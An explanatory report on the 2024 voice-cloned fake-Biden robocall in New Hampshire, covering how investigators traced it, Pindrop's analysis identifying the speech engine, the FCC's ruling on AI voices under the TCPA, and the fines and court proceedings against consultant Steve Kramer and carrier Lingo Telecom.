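# The fake-Biden robocall of 2024: the FCC ruling, the fines and the trial of Steve Kramer

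## How were the calls traced, and what did Pindrop's analysis add?

The fake-Biden robocall went out to New Hampshire voters on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. It used a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's and told Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid an acquaintance to imitate Biden's voice with AI, a technique called voice cloning.

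The official response lasted almost two years. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million and reached a $1 million settlement with Lingo Telecom, a carrier that had put many of the calls onto the network. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. In November 2025, a federal court entered a civil judgment against him.

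Telephone companies and investigators worked out who had sent the calls, while Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, identified the software that had made the voice. The later actions against Kramer and Lingo relied almost entirely on the telephone records and subpoenas, and very little on the audio.

### The weekend of the calls

Biden had stayed off the New Hampshire ballot in deference to South Carolina, which now came first in the Democratic calendar, and his New Hampshire supporters were asking people to write his name in. The campaign of Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman running against Biden, paid Kramer $260,000 in December and January for help getting onto the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, according to the Associated Press' *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024). The campaign denounced the calls, and Kramer has always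 said it knew nothing about them.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined Kramer, contains the most detailed account of what he did that weekend, because by then the agency had his emails. On Friday 19 January Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that delivers recorded messages by phone, to make perhaps 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance who was experienced with AI tools. The FCC withheld the acquaintance's name, but Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, had already identified himself to reporters. Carpenter used software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning startup, and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 through Venmo.

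Kramer told investigators that he wrote the script and that he included the word "malarkey" because it is Biden's catchphrase and gets people's attention. The key line was "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Voting in the New Hampshire primary does not stop anyone from voting in November, but a listener who thought the advice came from the president might well not check.

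Later on Saturday Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting the audio and a file titled "New Hampshire DEM FEB 2020 Presidential voters". He still needed a number to show on the caller ID (sending a false one is called spoofing). He looked up the federal filings of Granite for America, the political committee behind the write-in effort, and found the name and phone number of its treasurer, Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. On Sunday he told Voice Broadcasting to use her number. He later said he wanted a New Hampshire number because people there are more likely to pick up for one. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing sentence, the only one not in the Biden voice, which told listeners to call Sullivan's number to be taken off the list.

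Kramer had asked for the calls to start at 6:15 in the evening. At 6:17 a man rang Sullivan about a political call he had just received from her number, and she dismissed it. By about eight o'clock she had received ten more calls from numbers she did not know. She rang one back, and a woman told her that President Biden had phoned and that the caller ID had shown the name of Sullivan's spouse, who holds the phone account. Voice Broadcasting had already placed the last of the 9,581 calls at 7:12.

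Sullivan wrote to the state attorney general's office the next morning, and the office opened an investigation that day. It told voters to disregard the message and said that the voice appeared to be artificial (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit*, 2024).

### Which software made the voice

NBC News had reported that identifying the program behind the audio was nearly impossible. On 25 January, four days after the calls, Pindrop's chief executive offered an answer in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). A text-to-speech (TTS) engine is software that turns a written script into spoken audio. Such engines leave small irregularities in the sound, and Pindrop's method depends on those irregularities differing between engines.

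Pindrop's system removed silence, noise and music from a 39-second clip of the call, then reduced the sampling rate to 8 kHz to match telephone audio. It cut the clip into 155 quarter-second segments and gave each a "liveness" score from 0 for synthetic speech to 1 for a real human. Pindrop treats anything under 0.3 as fake. The Biden audio's score fell below 0.3 after two seconds and stayed there.

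That showed only that the voice was synthetic. To identify its source, Pindrop used a neural network to condense the audio's frequency and timing patterns into a vector it calls a "fakeprint", then compared the result with 122 text-to-speech (TTS) systems. It estimated a 99% likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". The company also concluded that somebody had typed the words, which ruled out a mimic speaking through a voice changer.

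Balasubramaniyan also said the irregularities were strong in words full of hissing consonants, such as "preference" and "difference", and in phrases Biden has probably never spoken, like the instruction to press two. He said they were weak in "What a bunch of malarkey", which Biden often says.

The 99% figure covers ElevenLabs and anything built from similar components, so it is less specific than the post's headline. Pindrop keeps its models private, and Balasubramaniyan gave no error rate for the match. As a cross-check, he cited ElevenLabs' public classifier for detecting its own output, which rated the clip 84% likely to be the company's work. But Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*, reported that the classifier returned 2% for the recording they got from the attorney general's office and 84% only for the copy Pindrop had cleaned up, so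 the check was not fully independent of Pindrop. The classifier may simply work badly on anything other than the original file, and outsiders had only recordings of a phone call. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher in Buffalo, also judged ElevenLabs the likely source, though he too used the ElevenLabs classifier.

Phone audio was hard for other detectors as well. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, tried four detection tools on the robocall, and only one flagged it as likely AI. Pindrop had a commercial interest in its finding. On 20 February, Pindrop (2024) launched a deepfake-detection product and credited it with the Biden finding. Pindrop says its engineers began working with the call-monitoring firm YouMail the day after they identified the engine, and that this grew into a commercial partnership.

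The finding nevertheless proved correct. NBC News reported on 23 February that Carpenter had used ElevenLabs, and the FCC later adopted that as fact.

On 26 January, the day after Pindrop's post, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024) reported, citing one anonymous source, that ElevenLabs had traced the audio to a user and suspended the account. The company would not comment on specific incidents. It allowed clones of politicians for obvious parody, which the robocall was not. It also required a credit card from anyone who wanted to clone a voice, so four weeks before Carpenter came forward, it presumably already held payment details for whoever made the clip. Murphy and colleagues reported that it was unclear whether ElevenLabs had passed any of this to New Hampshire.

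### Who sent the calls

Kramer seems to have thought the call could not be traced because it was spoofed. In a declaration for a civil lawsuit, Carpenter recalled Kramer telling him so.

A caller with the right equipment can make any number appear as the caller ID, but each company that carries a call knows which company or customer handed it over. A traceback follows those handovers backwards, one company at a time, to the party that sent the call. In the United States, the FCC has registered the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium run by the trade association USTelecom, to do this work.

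Kramer's calls had travelled from Voice Broadcasting, over the equipment of Life Corporation, a Texas company, to Lingo and other carriers. Investigators traced this route in reverse. The monitoring services YouMail and Nomorobo helped state officials identify particular calls, and the officials asked the Industry Traceback Group to trace them. The group's response to an FCC subpoena is dated 31 January. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which formally proposed to fine Lingo, the group identified Lingo as the originating provider, or first carrier in the path, for 3,978 of the calls. Lingo had named Life as the customer that sent them.

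The authorities announced their actions against Lingo and Life on 6 February. The FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter and told all other US voice providers that they could block Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with the illegal calls within 48 hours. New Hampshire issued a cease-and-desist order to Life under its voter-suppression law, and a task force of state attorneys general sent Life a warning letter. Lingo had already cut off Life's service.

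The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) named Life and its founding owner, Walter Monk, as the source of the calls, and said officials were still investigating whether Life had worked with or for anyone else. On 7 February, the day after the update, Life told the FCC in response to a subpoena that Voice Broadcasting, which has the same owners, had used Life's equipment to make the calls for its client, Steve Kramer. Life also confirmed the spoofed number and the figure of 9,581 calls. The FCC cites the same response for Kramer's emailed instructions to Voice Broadcasting.

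The FCC had Kramer's name within seventeen days of the calls, more than two weeks before the public did. The carriers' handover records led only as far as Life. A company under subpoena was able to supply the rest because Kramer had ordered the job by email as an ordinary customer. He might have been much harder to find if he had hired the dialling firm under a false name.

The number of calls is slightly less certain than the route they took. Nomorobo had estimated between 5,000 and 25,000, and Kramer told investigators he had sent the message to 5,000 people. In May 2024, shortly before the FCC proposed its fine, Lingo reported that it had handled 13,235 calls from Life showing Sullivan's number, more than Life's total for all carriers. Lingo had signed the calls with the highest caller-ID rating, which led to the FCC's case against it. The FCC had no time to check the new figure, so it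 left it out of its calculations and was still using 9,581 in September.

Kramer's name became public separately, through Carpenter, who had learned of the criminal investigations, become nervous and contacted an NBC reporter. His account came out on 23 February. Carpenter told the Associated Press that he had believed Kramer worked for Biden, and that Kramer had pitched the fake voice as a way to save the candidate a trip to the studio. He had texts to show, including one from the Monday after the calls with a link to a news story and the message "Shhhhhhh". He said that when he called Kramer to ask what was going on, Kramer told him to delete all the emails.

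Kramer admitted it three days later, on 26 February. *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024) reported that he said he was frustrated with how slowly governments were regulating AI in politics and wanted to give the country a wake-up call. He said he had acted alone and that the companies that carried the calls did not know what he was doing. He estimated that he had spent about $500 and got $5 million worth of media coverage. He denied that the calls had suppressed turnout, and pointed out that Biden won the primary easily as a write-in.

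Some of the evidence fits that story. Kramer told investigators that he had picked Sullivan partly for her media contacts, which would be an odd choice if he wanted the robocall to go unnoticed. The advice to delete the emails, if Carpenter remembers it correctly, and the five weeks of silence fit the story badly. Kramer told Ramer that he had meant to keep quiet until after the South Carolina primary, but that Carpenter spoke out first.

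He said that by then he had received an FCC subpoena. On 29 February he sat for a recorded interview of more than two hours with federal and state investigators, and on 20 March he and Carpenter each handed over records.

### What the software finding did for enforcement

Pindrop's analysis added little, judging by the FCC's footnotes. The FCC cited Pindrop's post once in the forfeiture order, beside the NBC report, to support the statement that Carpenter made the audio with ElevenLabs' software. It relied on Life's call records, the emails and texts, and Kramer's own words in the interview to hold him liable.

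Better forensics would not have changed this, because the FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, and a violation of that law does not depend on what the message contains. The 2009 law bans spoofing with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC did cite the fake voice as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive. For that, it had to show that the voice was an imitation and that Kramer knew it, but not which engine had produced it. Kramer had already said himself that the voice was an imitation and that he knew it.

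Pindrop's finding could have mattered more in a case where investigators couldn't trace the phone calls. Once they know which speech engine made a clip, they can ask the company behind it whose account was used. Here that would have led them to Carpenter, who had Kramer's texts. That route would have been less direct than getting Kramer's name from Life, which identified him on 7 February. The FCC's order cites no records from ElevenLabs.

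New Hampshire relied on the analysis even less. State officials had judged the voice artificial three days before Pindrop published. In its update of 6 February, the New Hampshire Department of Justice said it could not confirm media reports about ElevenLabs. It thanked YouMail, Nomorobo and the Industry Traceback Group but did not mention Pindrop. Neither Pindrop nor ElevenLabs appears in the department's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024), the announcement of Kramer's indictment on 23 May, or in the FCC (2024) press release about his proposed fine, issued the same day. Both documents came out a year before the trial, so they cannot show whether prosecutors presented the analysis to the jury.

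## What did the FCC's ruling on AI-generated voices change?

On 8 February 2024, two days after the authorities announced their actions against Lingo and Life, the FCC released a ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), the main federal law against unwanted robocalls. The ruling confirmed that anyone using such a voice must follow the consent rules that already applied to recorded messages such as Kramer's, though the agency announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal.

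### Which calls need consent

The TCPA, which Congress passed in 1991, prohibits calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's prior consent, but it does not define either kind of voice. Emergency calls are exempt, and the FCC can exempt others, though it can exempt calls to mobile phones only if they cost the recipient nothing. For example, banks can send fraud alerts to customers' mobile phones without consent under a 2015 exemption described in the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order on how people withdraw consent. The FCC's rules require written consent for calls that advertise or sell something.

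The rules for political calls depend on the kind of phone. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), a 1992 FCC order exempted noncommercial recorded calls to home landlines from the consent requirement. A campaign can now make up to three such calls to a landline in any 30 days without consent, as long as it offers an automated way to opt out and keeps a do-not-call list. It needs consent to play the same recording to the voter's mobile. On either phone, the message must begin with the name of whoever is responsible for the call.

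The FCC can fine callers who break these rules, and the people they called can sue. The TCPA entitles a successful plaintiff to $500 for each unlawful call, or their actual losses if those are higher. A judge can triple the award if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. State attorneys general can sue for the same amounts on behalf of their residents. If all 9,581 of Kramer's calls broke the TCPA, the damages could total about $4.8 million, or $14.4 million if tripled.

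### What the FCC decided

The FCC had begun considering the issue before Kramer's calls. On 16 November 2023 it opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls, and wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall within the existing restrictions. On 16 January 2024, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general urged it to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. The commissioners adopted the ruling unanimously on 2 February, and it took effect when it was released on 8 February. The robocall may have sped up their decision. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks used it as the first example in his statement supporting the ruling.

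The FCC reasoned in its four-page ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), that cloned voices are artificial because "a person is not speaking them". It cited *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that artificial voices include human-sounding voices produced by AI. The court made this remark in passing, since the case was about text messages. The FCC added that the voice is also prerecorded when AI software plays a recording. Nobody who commented on the inquiry opposed these conclusions.

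The FCC also dealt with calls that have a live person on the caller's end. Some call centres use soundboards, which let an employee click on recorded phrases instead of talking. In 2020 the FCC ruled that these calls still need consent because they use a recorded voice. In its new ruling, it applied the same reasoning to AI voices, whether the software invents the voice or copies a real person's.

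The FCC also refused to make an exception for technology presented as equivalent to a live agent. This matters for AI systems that hold conversations, because they compose their answers during the call. Their voices are therefore hard to describe as prerecorded, but under the ruling they are plainly artificial.

### "Illegal", according to the headline

Under the FCC's ruling, a company or campaign can call people with an AI voice if it has their consent and identifies itself. The ruling is narrower than the headline of the agency's press release, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal" (FCC, 2024). The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, included the consent condition in her statement.

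The law firm Wiley made the same point the next day in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), describing AI-voice calls as legal but subject to a range of restrictions. Wiley also represented Lingo, but the text of the ruling supports its reading.

The headline was most misleading about political calls. The ruling kept the landline exemption, so a campaign can still call people's landlines with an AI voice without their consent. The FCC also did not require callers to disclose that a voice is AI-generated or to get permission from the person whose voice they copy. The TCPA's consent rule applies equally to honest and dishonest messages, though other laws may punish a caller for deceiving people.

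### Did Kramer's calls need a new ruling?

Kramer's calls probably broke the TCPA even without the ruling. Carpenter made the audio on Saturday and Voice Broadcasting played it on Sunday, so the voice was prerecorded. Even if Biden had recorded the message himself, Kramer would have needed consent to play it to people's mobiles. The exemption for political calls might have let him call landlines without consent, but the FCC requires prerecorded messages to name the person responsible on landlines too, and this one did not name Kramer.

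The FCC had already used the TCPA against deceptive election calls. In 2023 it fined Jacob Wohl, Jack Burkman and Burkman's firm $5,134,000 over robocalls they made in 2020. According to Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, the calls went to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas and falsely warned that voting by mail could expose them to arrest and debt collection. The FCC did not need a ruling on AI to impose this fine. Starks cited the fine in a footnote to his statement.

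There was also little disagreement about whether the law covered AI voices. According to *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI*, all the witnesses at a 2023 Senate hearing, including one of Wiley's lawyers, agreed that the TCPA applied to AI voices in robocalls.

The FCC said in its press release that state attorneys general could previously target the outcome of an unwanted AI robocall, such as a fraud, but that the ruling made the use of the AI voice itself illegal. That overstates the change, at least for recorded messages, which already required consent whatever their purpose.

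Starks made the more modest argument that the ruling would give the attorneys general certainty about their authority. He was probably right, because Congress had left "artificial" undefined, and a company with a conversational AI system could have argued that its calls were neither recorded nor artificial.

The FCC did not base either of its penalties on the ruling, which came out 18 days after the calls. It fined Kramer for spoofing and pursued Lingo over the way the company had vouched for the caller ID. The voters who sued Kramer brought a TCPA claim, but they could base it on the use of a recording, without relying on the ruling.

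### Judges no longer have to follow it

The ruling carries less weight in court now than it did in 2024. The Hobbs Act gives anyone who objects to an FCC order 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. Courts had long understood this to mean that a trial judge in a later lawsuit could not consider whether the FCC had misread the law, as the law firm Manatt explained in writing about *McLaughlin v. McKesson*.

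On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that view in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about advertising faxes. Trial judges must now decide for themselves what the TCPA means, while giving the FCC's reading "appropriate respect", according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *TCPA in Turmoil*. A company sued over AI-voice calls can therefore argue that the FCC misread the law, even though the 60-day period for challenging its ruling ended in April 2024.

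That would be a hard argument to win. The FCC's reading is close to the ordinary meaning of "artificial voice", and a company that had played a recording would still have to explain why the voice was not prerecorded. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, pointed out in *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* that the uncertainty undermines callers' defences as well as claims against them.

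Two federal courts have since rejected the FCC's rule that telemarketers need written consent for recorded or artificial-voice calls. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of Texas* that spoken consent is enough, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent* (2026). A federal court in Maryland also rejected the written-consent standard (*TCPA Tracker*, 2026). The FCC had repeated that standard in its AI ruling, so *Bradford* weakens the ruling for telemarketing. It makes little difference to political calls, which already did not need written consent.

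*Howard v. Republican National Committee*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in January 2026, may matter more to campaigns. The party had texted someone a video containing a recorded voice. The court held that the text was a call, but not one made with a prerecorded voice, because the recipient had to press play (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026)). On that reasoning, a campaign could text people a video with a cloned voice without breaking the TCPA's rule on artificial voices. Neither *Bradford* nor *Howard* involved an AI voice, so neither court had to decide whether the FCC's ruling was correct.

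### The stalled disclosure rules

In August 2024 the FCC proposed to make callers disclose their use of AI, which its February ruling had not done. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a set of proposed rules with the same title as the ruling, would have required anyone using an AI voice to tell the listener at the start of each call. Callers would also have had to mention AI when they asked people for consent. The FCC proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI to talk on the phone.

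The comment period closed in October 2024, and the proposal appears to have stalled. When the FCC set out a new round of changes to its TCPA rules in September 2026, its summary included nothing about disclosing AI.

A separate proposal from July 2024 would have required on-air disclosure of AI-generated content in political advertisements on television and radio, but would not have banned such content (TV Technology, *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*). The two Republican commissioners opposed the proposal. One of them, Brendan Carr, objected that it echoed an initiative of the Democratic National Committee and would regulate political speech "at the eleventh hour" (Carr, 2024, *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*). That October, Carr said he did not expect new rules before the election (Neenan, 2024, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely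 Before Election*).

Carr is now the FCC's chairman, and the advertising proposal also appears to have gone no further. In December 2025 he announced that the agency would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). President Trump had asked for this in an executive order. The order might affect the many state laws on AI in political advertising, according to the Nevada Broadcasters Association's *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2025).

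### A request to drop consent for political calls

On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers call mobiles with recorded or AI voices without the recipient's consent. The exemption would cover all noncommercial political callers and would be subject to the limits that already apply to landlines, including a maximum of three calls in 30 days and a way to opt out. The group argued that the current rules discourage political speech and that AI would help campaigns reach voters in more languages.

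An exemption like this would remove most of the protection that the 2024 ruling gave people who receive political calls. It could also cover AI systems that hold live conversations with voters, Swenson reported. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, told her that it would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Some state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology said granting the request could weaken a major deterrent.

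The FCC invited comments on 4 September in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), with replies due by 19 October, 15 days before the midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reports that an FCC spokesperson told Al Jazeera that seeking comment was routine and that the agency had no plans to move the petition towards an order.

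## Why were Steve Kramer and Lingo Telecom fined, and were the fines paid?

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for putting Kathy Sullivan's phone number on the caller ID and proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo for vouching for that number. Kramer has refused to pay. Lingo settled for $1 million in four instalments, but whether it paid them all is not publicly clear.

Both cases began on 23 May 2024, when the FCC's commissioners approved notices of apparent liability against Kramer and Lingo. Each notice set out the alleged violations and proposed a fine, which the accused could pay or contest in writing. The FCC can later reduce the amount or drop the case, but it cannot impose more than it proposed (FCC, 2024). If the written response does not persuade the FCC, the agency issues a forfeiture order.

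Kramer emailed the FCC the next day to confirm he had received his notice, but never gave a substantive answer. The FCC released a forfeiture order for the full $6 million on 30 September. Lingo defended itself during the investigation and settled in August, before the FCC reached a final decision.

### Kramer's offence was the false number

To fine Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, the FCC had to show that he knowingly caused the calls to carry a caller ID, that the caller ID was inaccurate or misleading, and that he acted with an intent the law forbids, in this case to defraud and cause harm. It did not have to show that the voice was cloned. If Kramer had played the same recording from his own number, he would probably have broken the TCPA but not the Truth in Caller ID Act.

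The first two elements were easy to prove. The FCC's rule covers anyone who causes a false caller ID "directly, or indirectly", so it applied to Kramer even though he did not dial the calls himself. He had given Voice Broadcasting the number, the recording, the list of voters and the starting time. When investigators asked whether he had supplied the former party chair's number, he answered, "Correct. That was a deliberate move by me." The number was inaccurate because it was not his, and misleading because it suggested that the call came from New Hampshire and from somebody in the Biden write-in campaign.

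To judge intent to defraud, the FCC used the traditional legal definition of fraud as a false statement about something important, made by someone who knows it is false and wants to deceive. A fraud lawsuit would also need a victim who acted on the statement. The Truth in Caller ID Act requires only the intent, so Kramer's argument that the calls had not reduced turnout was no defence.

The FCC found that the calls falsely conveyed that Biden had recorded the message, that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November, and that listeners could get off the list by calling Sullivan. The cloned voice was evidence of what Kramer wanted them to believe.

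The second statement is the most open to argument. The script told people to "save" their vote, but it never said outright that they could vote only once. The FCC inferred that Kramer, who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states, knew better and chose the wording to mislead. He could have disputed this, but he didn't answer the notice. He knew the other two statements were plainly false.

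The FCC also found that Kramer meant to harm Sullivan by sending her a stream of confused callers. He had told investigators that automated calls always bring a response, and sometimes complaints, so he asks campaigns for a phone line that will not get tied up. He said he used Sullivan's number because he knew she "would blow it up", which the FCC cited as evidence that he expected people to call her. He may instead have meant that she would turn the calls into a news story, which would fit his claim that he wanted publicity. Either way, he put her number on thousands of calls knowing that such calls bring responses.

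### How the FCC reached $6 million

The FCC started from $1,000 for each spoofed call, the figure it had used in earlier cases of mass spoofing. Its staff checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that all of them had shown Sullivan's number. The agency then doubled the rate to $2,000, because it considered Kramer's conduct deliberate, harmful and egregious:

3,000 calls × $2,000 = $6,000,000

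The fine depended heavily on how many calls the staff checked. At the same rate, Kramer's fine for all 9,581 calls would have been about $19.2 million, and the rules allowed up to $14,067 per call. The FCC explained that checking every call can take a long time, and that a fine based on a sample can be large enough to punish and deter.

The FCC doubled Kramer's fine partly because he showed no remorse and publicly claimed that he was justified. He had described the robocall as a wake-up call about AI, and on a podcast he had compared himself to someone who gets through airport security and then helps a security agency fix the flaws. He had also told investigators that he would not apologise to the people he called.

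Nathan Simington, one of the two Republican commissioners, dissented from the final order. He issued no statement with it, so it is unclear whether he objected to this fine or to the FCC's power to impose fines at all. A Supreme Court ruling earlier that year had put that power in question.

### What Lingo vouched for

Lingo's case concerned STIR/SHAKEN, the system that US carriers use to sign calls. The FCC has required carriers to use it on the internet-based parts of their networks since 30 June 2021, with some exceptions.

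The originating provider decides how far it can vouch for the number on the caller ID. It records its rating in a piece of data attached to the call and signs that data with a digital certificate. The data travels with the call through any other carriers on the route. The last carrier checks the signature, then uses the rating, along with other information, to help decide whether to block the call or mark it as suspicious. There are three ratings:

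- **A:** The carrier put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B:** The carrier put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number.
- **C:** The carrier has no relationship with whoever started the call. This is common for calls arriving from abroad.

A signature shows which carrier vouched for a number, but a careless carrier can sign a false number as easily as a real one.

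Lingo gave an A to all 3,978 calls that the FCC linked to it. It knew its customer, Life, which had been with it for 16 years, but not whether Life had any right to use Sullivan's number, which came from another carrier. Lingo's policy was to give calls from such numbers an A anyway if the customer certified that it had checked the numbers.

Life made that promise on 2 July 2021, on a one-page tick-box form. The form covered any number Life might use in future, and Lingo was still relying on it two and a half years later. On these facts, a B would have been the accurate rating.

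Lingo's explanation also changed. In February 2024 it told the FCC a switch had "inadvertently" given Life's calls an A-level attestation. In March it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The FCC wrote that it remained unclear which account was accurate.

The FCC had never set a standard fine for a wrong rating, so it used the $1,000-per-call figure from its spoofing cases. Its staff verified 2,000 of the calls, which came to $2 million, and it did not adjust that amount. It did not use the higher figure of 13,235 calls, which Lingo disclosed only eight days before the vote. A fine for all of those calls would have been $13.2 million, but the FCC might not have included them all, since it had included only about half of the calls it already knew about.

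The FCC was less consistent about how much difference Lingo's mistake had made. It wrote in one part of the notice that proper customer checks could have limited the consequences of Kramer's scheme, and in another that they would likely have exposed the hoax and prevented those consequences. The first claim is easier to believe, because although an A-level attestation made the calls less likely to be blocked, a B-level attestation would not have stopped them, and by the FCC's figures other carriers had put more than half of the calls on the network.

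### Was the FCC making up the rule?

Lingo argued that Life's certification was enough. The industry standard that the FCC had adopted gave this argument some support. One of its examples of how a carrier can verify a number is to establish that the customer is authorised to use it, for instance "by business agreement".

Simington thought this defence was unsympathetic but reasonable, because the FCC had never required anything stricter. He wrote that Lingo "probably complied with industry standards". He complained that the FCC was creating new standards by punishing a company for breaking them, and that carriers still did not know whether they had to rewrite all of their contracts or what the new ones should say. He accepted that an emergency can justify doing this, but said the FCC should then immediately write clear rules.

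Carr, the other Republican, was more guarded. He warned against "rulemaking through enforcement" and penalising companies that had relied in good faith on earlier FCC decisions. He stressed that the notice was not final and that he would keep an open mind. Both men nevertheless concurred in proposing the fine.

The majority answered that an A rating means the carrier itself has verified the number. The carrier could do this in various ways, but it could not use a blanket form to hand the whole job to its customer and then never check whether the customer was doing it. The FCC also cited guidance from the body that oversees the signing system, which lists an A on an illegally spoofed call as an example of an improper rating. Separately, FCC rules already required carriers to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep customers from making illegal calls.

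The majority had the better argument about this form, since Lingo could not have learned anything about Sullivan's number from it. But the standard used the term "business agreement", and a carrier reading it in 2021 could not have known how detailed an agreement had to be. Lingo settled, so no court had to decide the question.

### Lingo's settlement

Lingo and the FCC's Enforcement Bureau settled on 21 August 2024 through a consent decree, which the bureau adopted in the FCC's *Order* (2024). Lingo agreed to pay $100,000 within 30 days and three further instalments of $300,000 each, the last due in August 2025. In the forfeiture order against Kramer, Chairwoman Rosenworcel described the carrier as "ultimately paying $1,000,000", but only the first $100,000 had fallen due by then.

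The decree described Lingo's conduct more favourably than the notice had. In May the FCC had written that Lingo relied solely on the form, but the decree said that Lingo had also considered its past research on Life and the pattern of Life's calls over 16 years. Lingo admitted that it had taken no further steps to find out whether Life's customers could use the number. It made this admission only for the purposes of the decree and FCC civil enforcement, and did not admit to breaking the rule.

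The most important change was to Lingo's signing policy, which now lets the company give a call an A only if the company itself supplied the caller's number. Under that rule, Lingo could not have given an A to any call showing Sullivan's number.

Lingo must also collect more information from business customers that connect their phone systems to its network. It must confirm details such as a customer's legal name and address using records like a government document, a lease or a utility bill. It must check what the customer does and whether any court or agency has ruled against the customer over robocalls. It cannot accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency as payment for carrying calls.

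These checks might expose a sham company, but they would have done little to stop Kramer. There were two companies between him and Lingo, so Lingo could have verified every detail about Life without learning his name.

The decree requires Lingo to report violations within 15 days of discovering them and to file regular compliance reports. These duties last 36 months, until August 2027, and the FCC can add a year for each violation.

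### Can the government collect Kramer's $6 million?

The FCC gave Kramer 30 days to pay. His acquittal in June 2025 left the fine in place, and that November he was still refusing to pay it, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. The FCC did not respond to AP's requests for comment.

The FCC cannot take the money from Kramer's wages or bank account. It can refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which then decides whether to sue in federal court. The department does not appear to have sued Kramer over the fine.

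AT&T and Verizon have challenged the FCC's power to impose fines this way, after it fined them about $57 million and $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to a jury in most civil lawsuits over money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had violated that right by imposing penalties for fraud through internal proceedings. AT&T and Verizon argued that the FCC's fines had the same flaw. The Fifth Circuit agreed and threw out AT&T's fine, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld Verizon's.

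The FCC had used the same procedure against Kramer, so a victory for the companies would have given him a strong argument against his own fine. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026, but it did so because a forfeiture order does not oblige anybody to pay (*FCC v. AT&T, Inc*, 2026). The recipient owes no interest and faces no penalty for ignoring it, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against them in its other proceedings. Only a court can order payment, after a new trial in which the defendant can have a jury.

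Kramer therefore does not yet legally owe the $6 million. An unpaid order does not give the government a claim on his property, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). When the FCC fined him, Rosenworcel warned robocallers that "we will find you and you will pay", but her agency had no power to enforce payment.

AT&T and Verizon had already paid their fines when they challenged them. Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, agreed with the rest of the court about the Seventh Amendment but wanted to refund the companies because they had paid in the good-faith belief that they had to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The paper also suggests that more people may now refuse to pay and wait for the government to sue.

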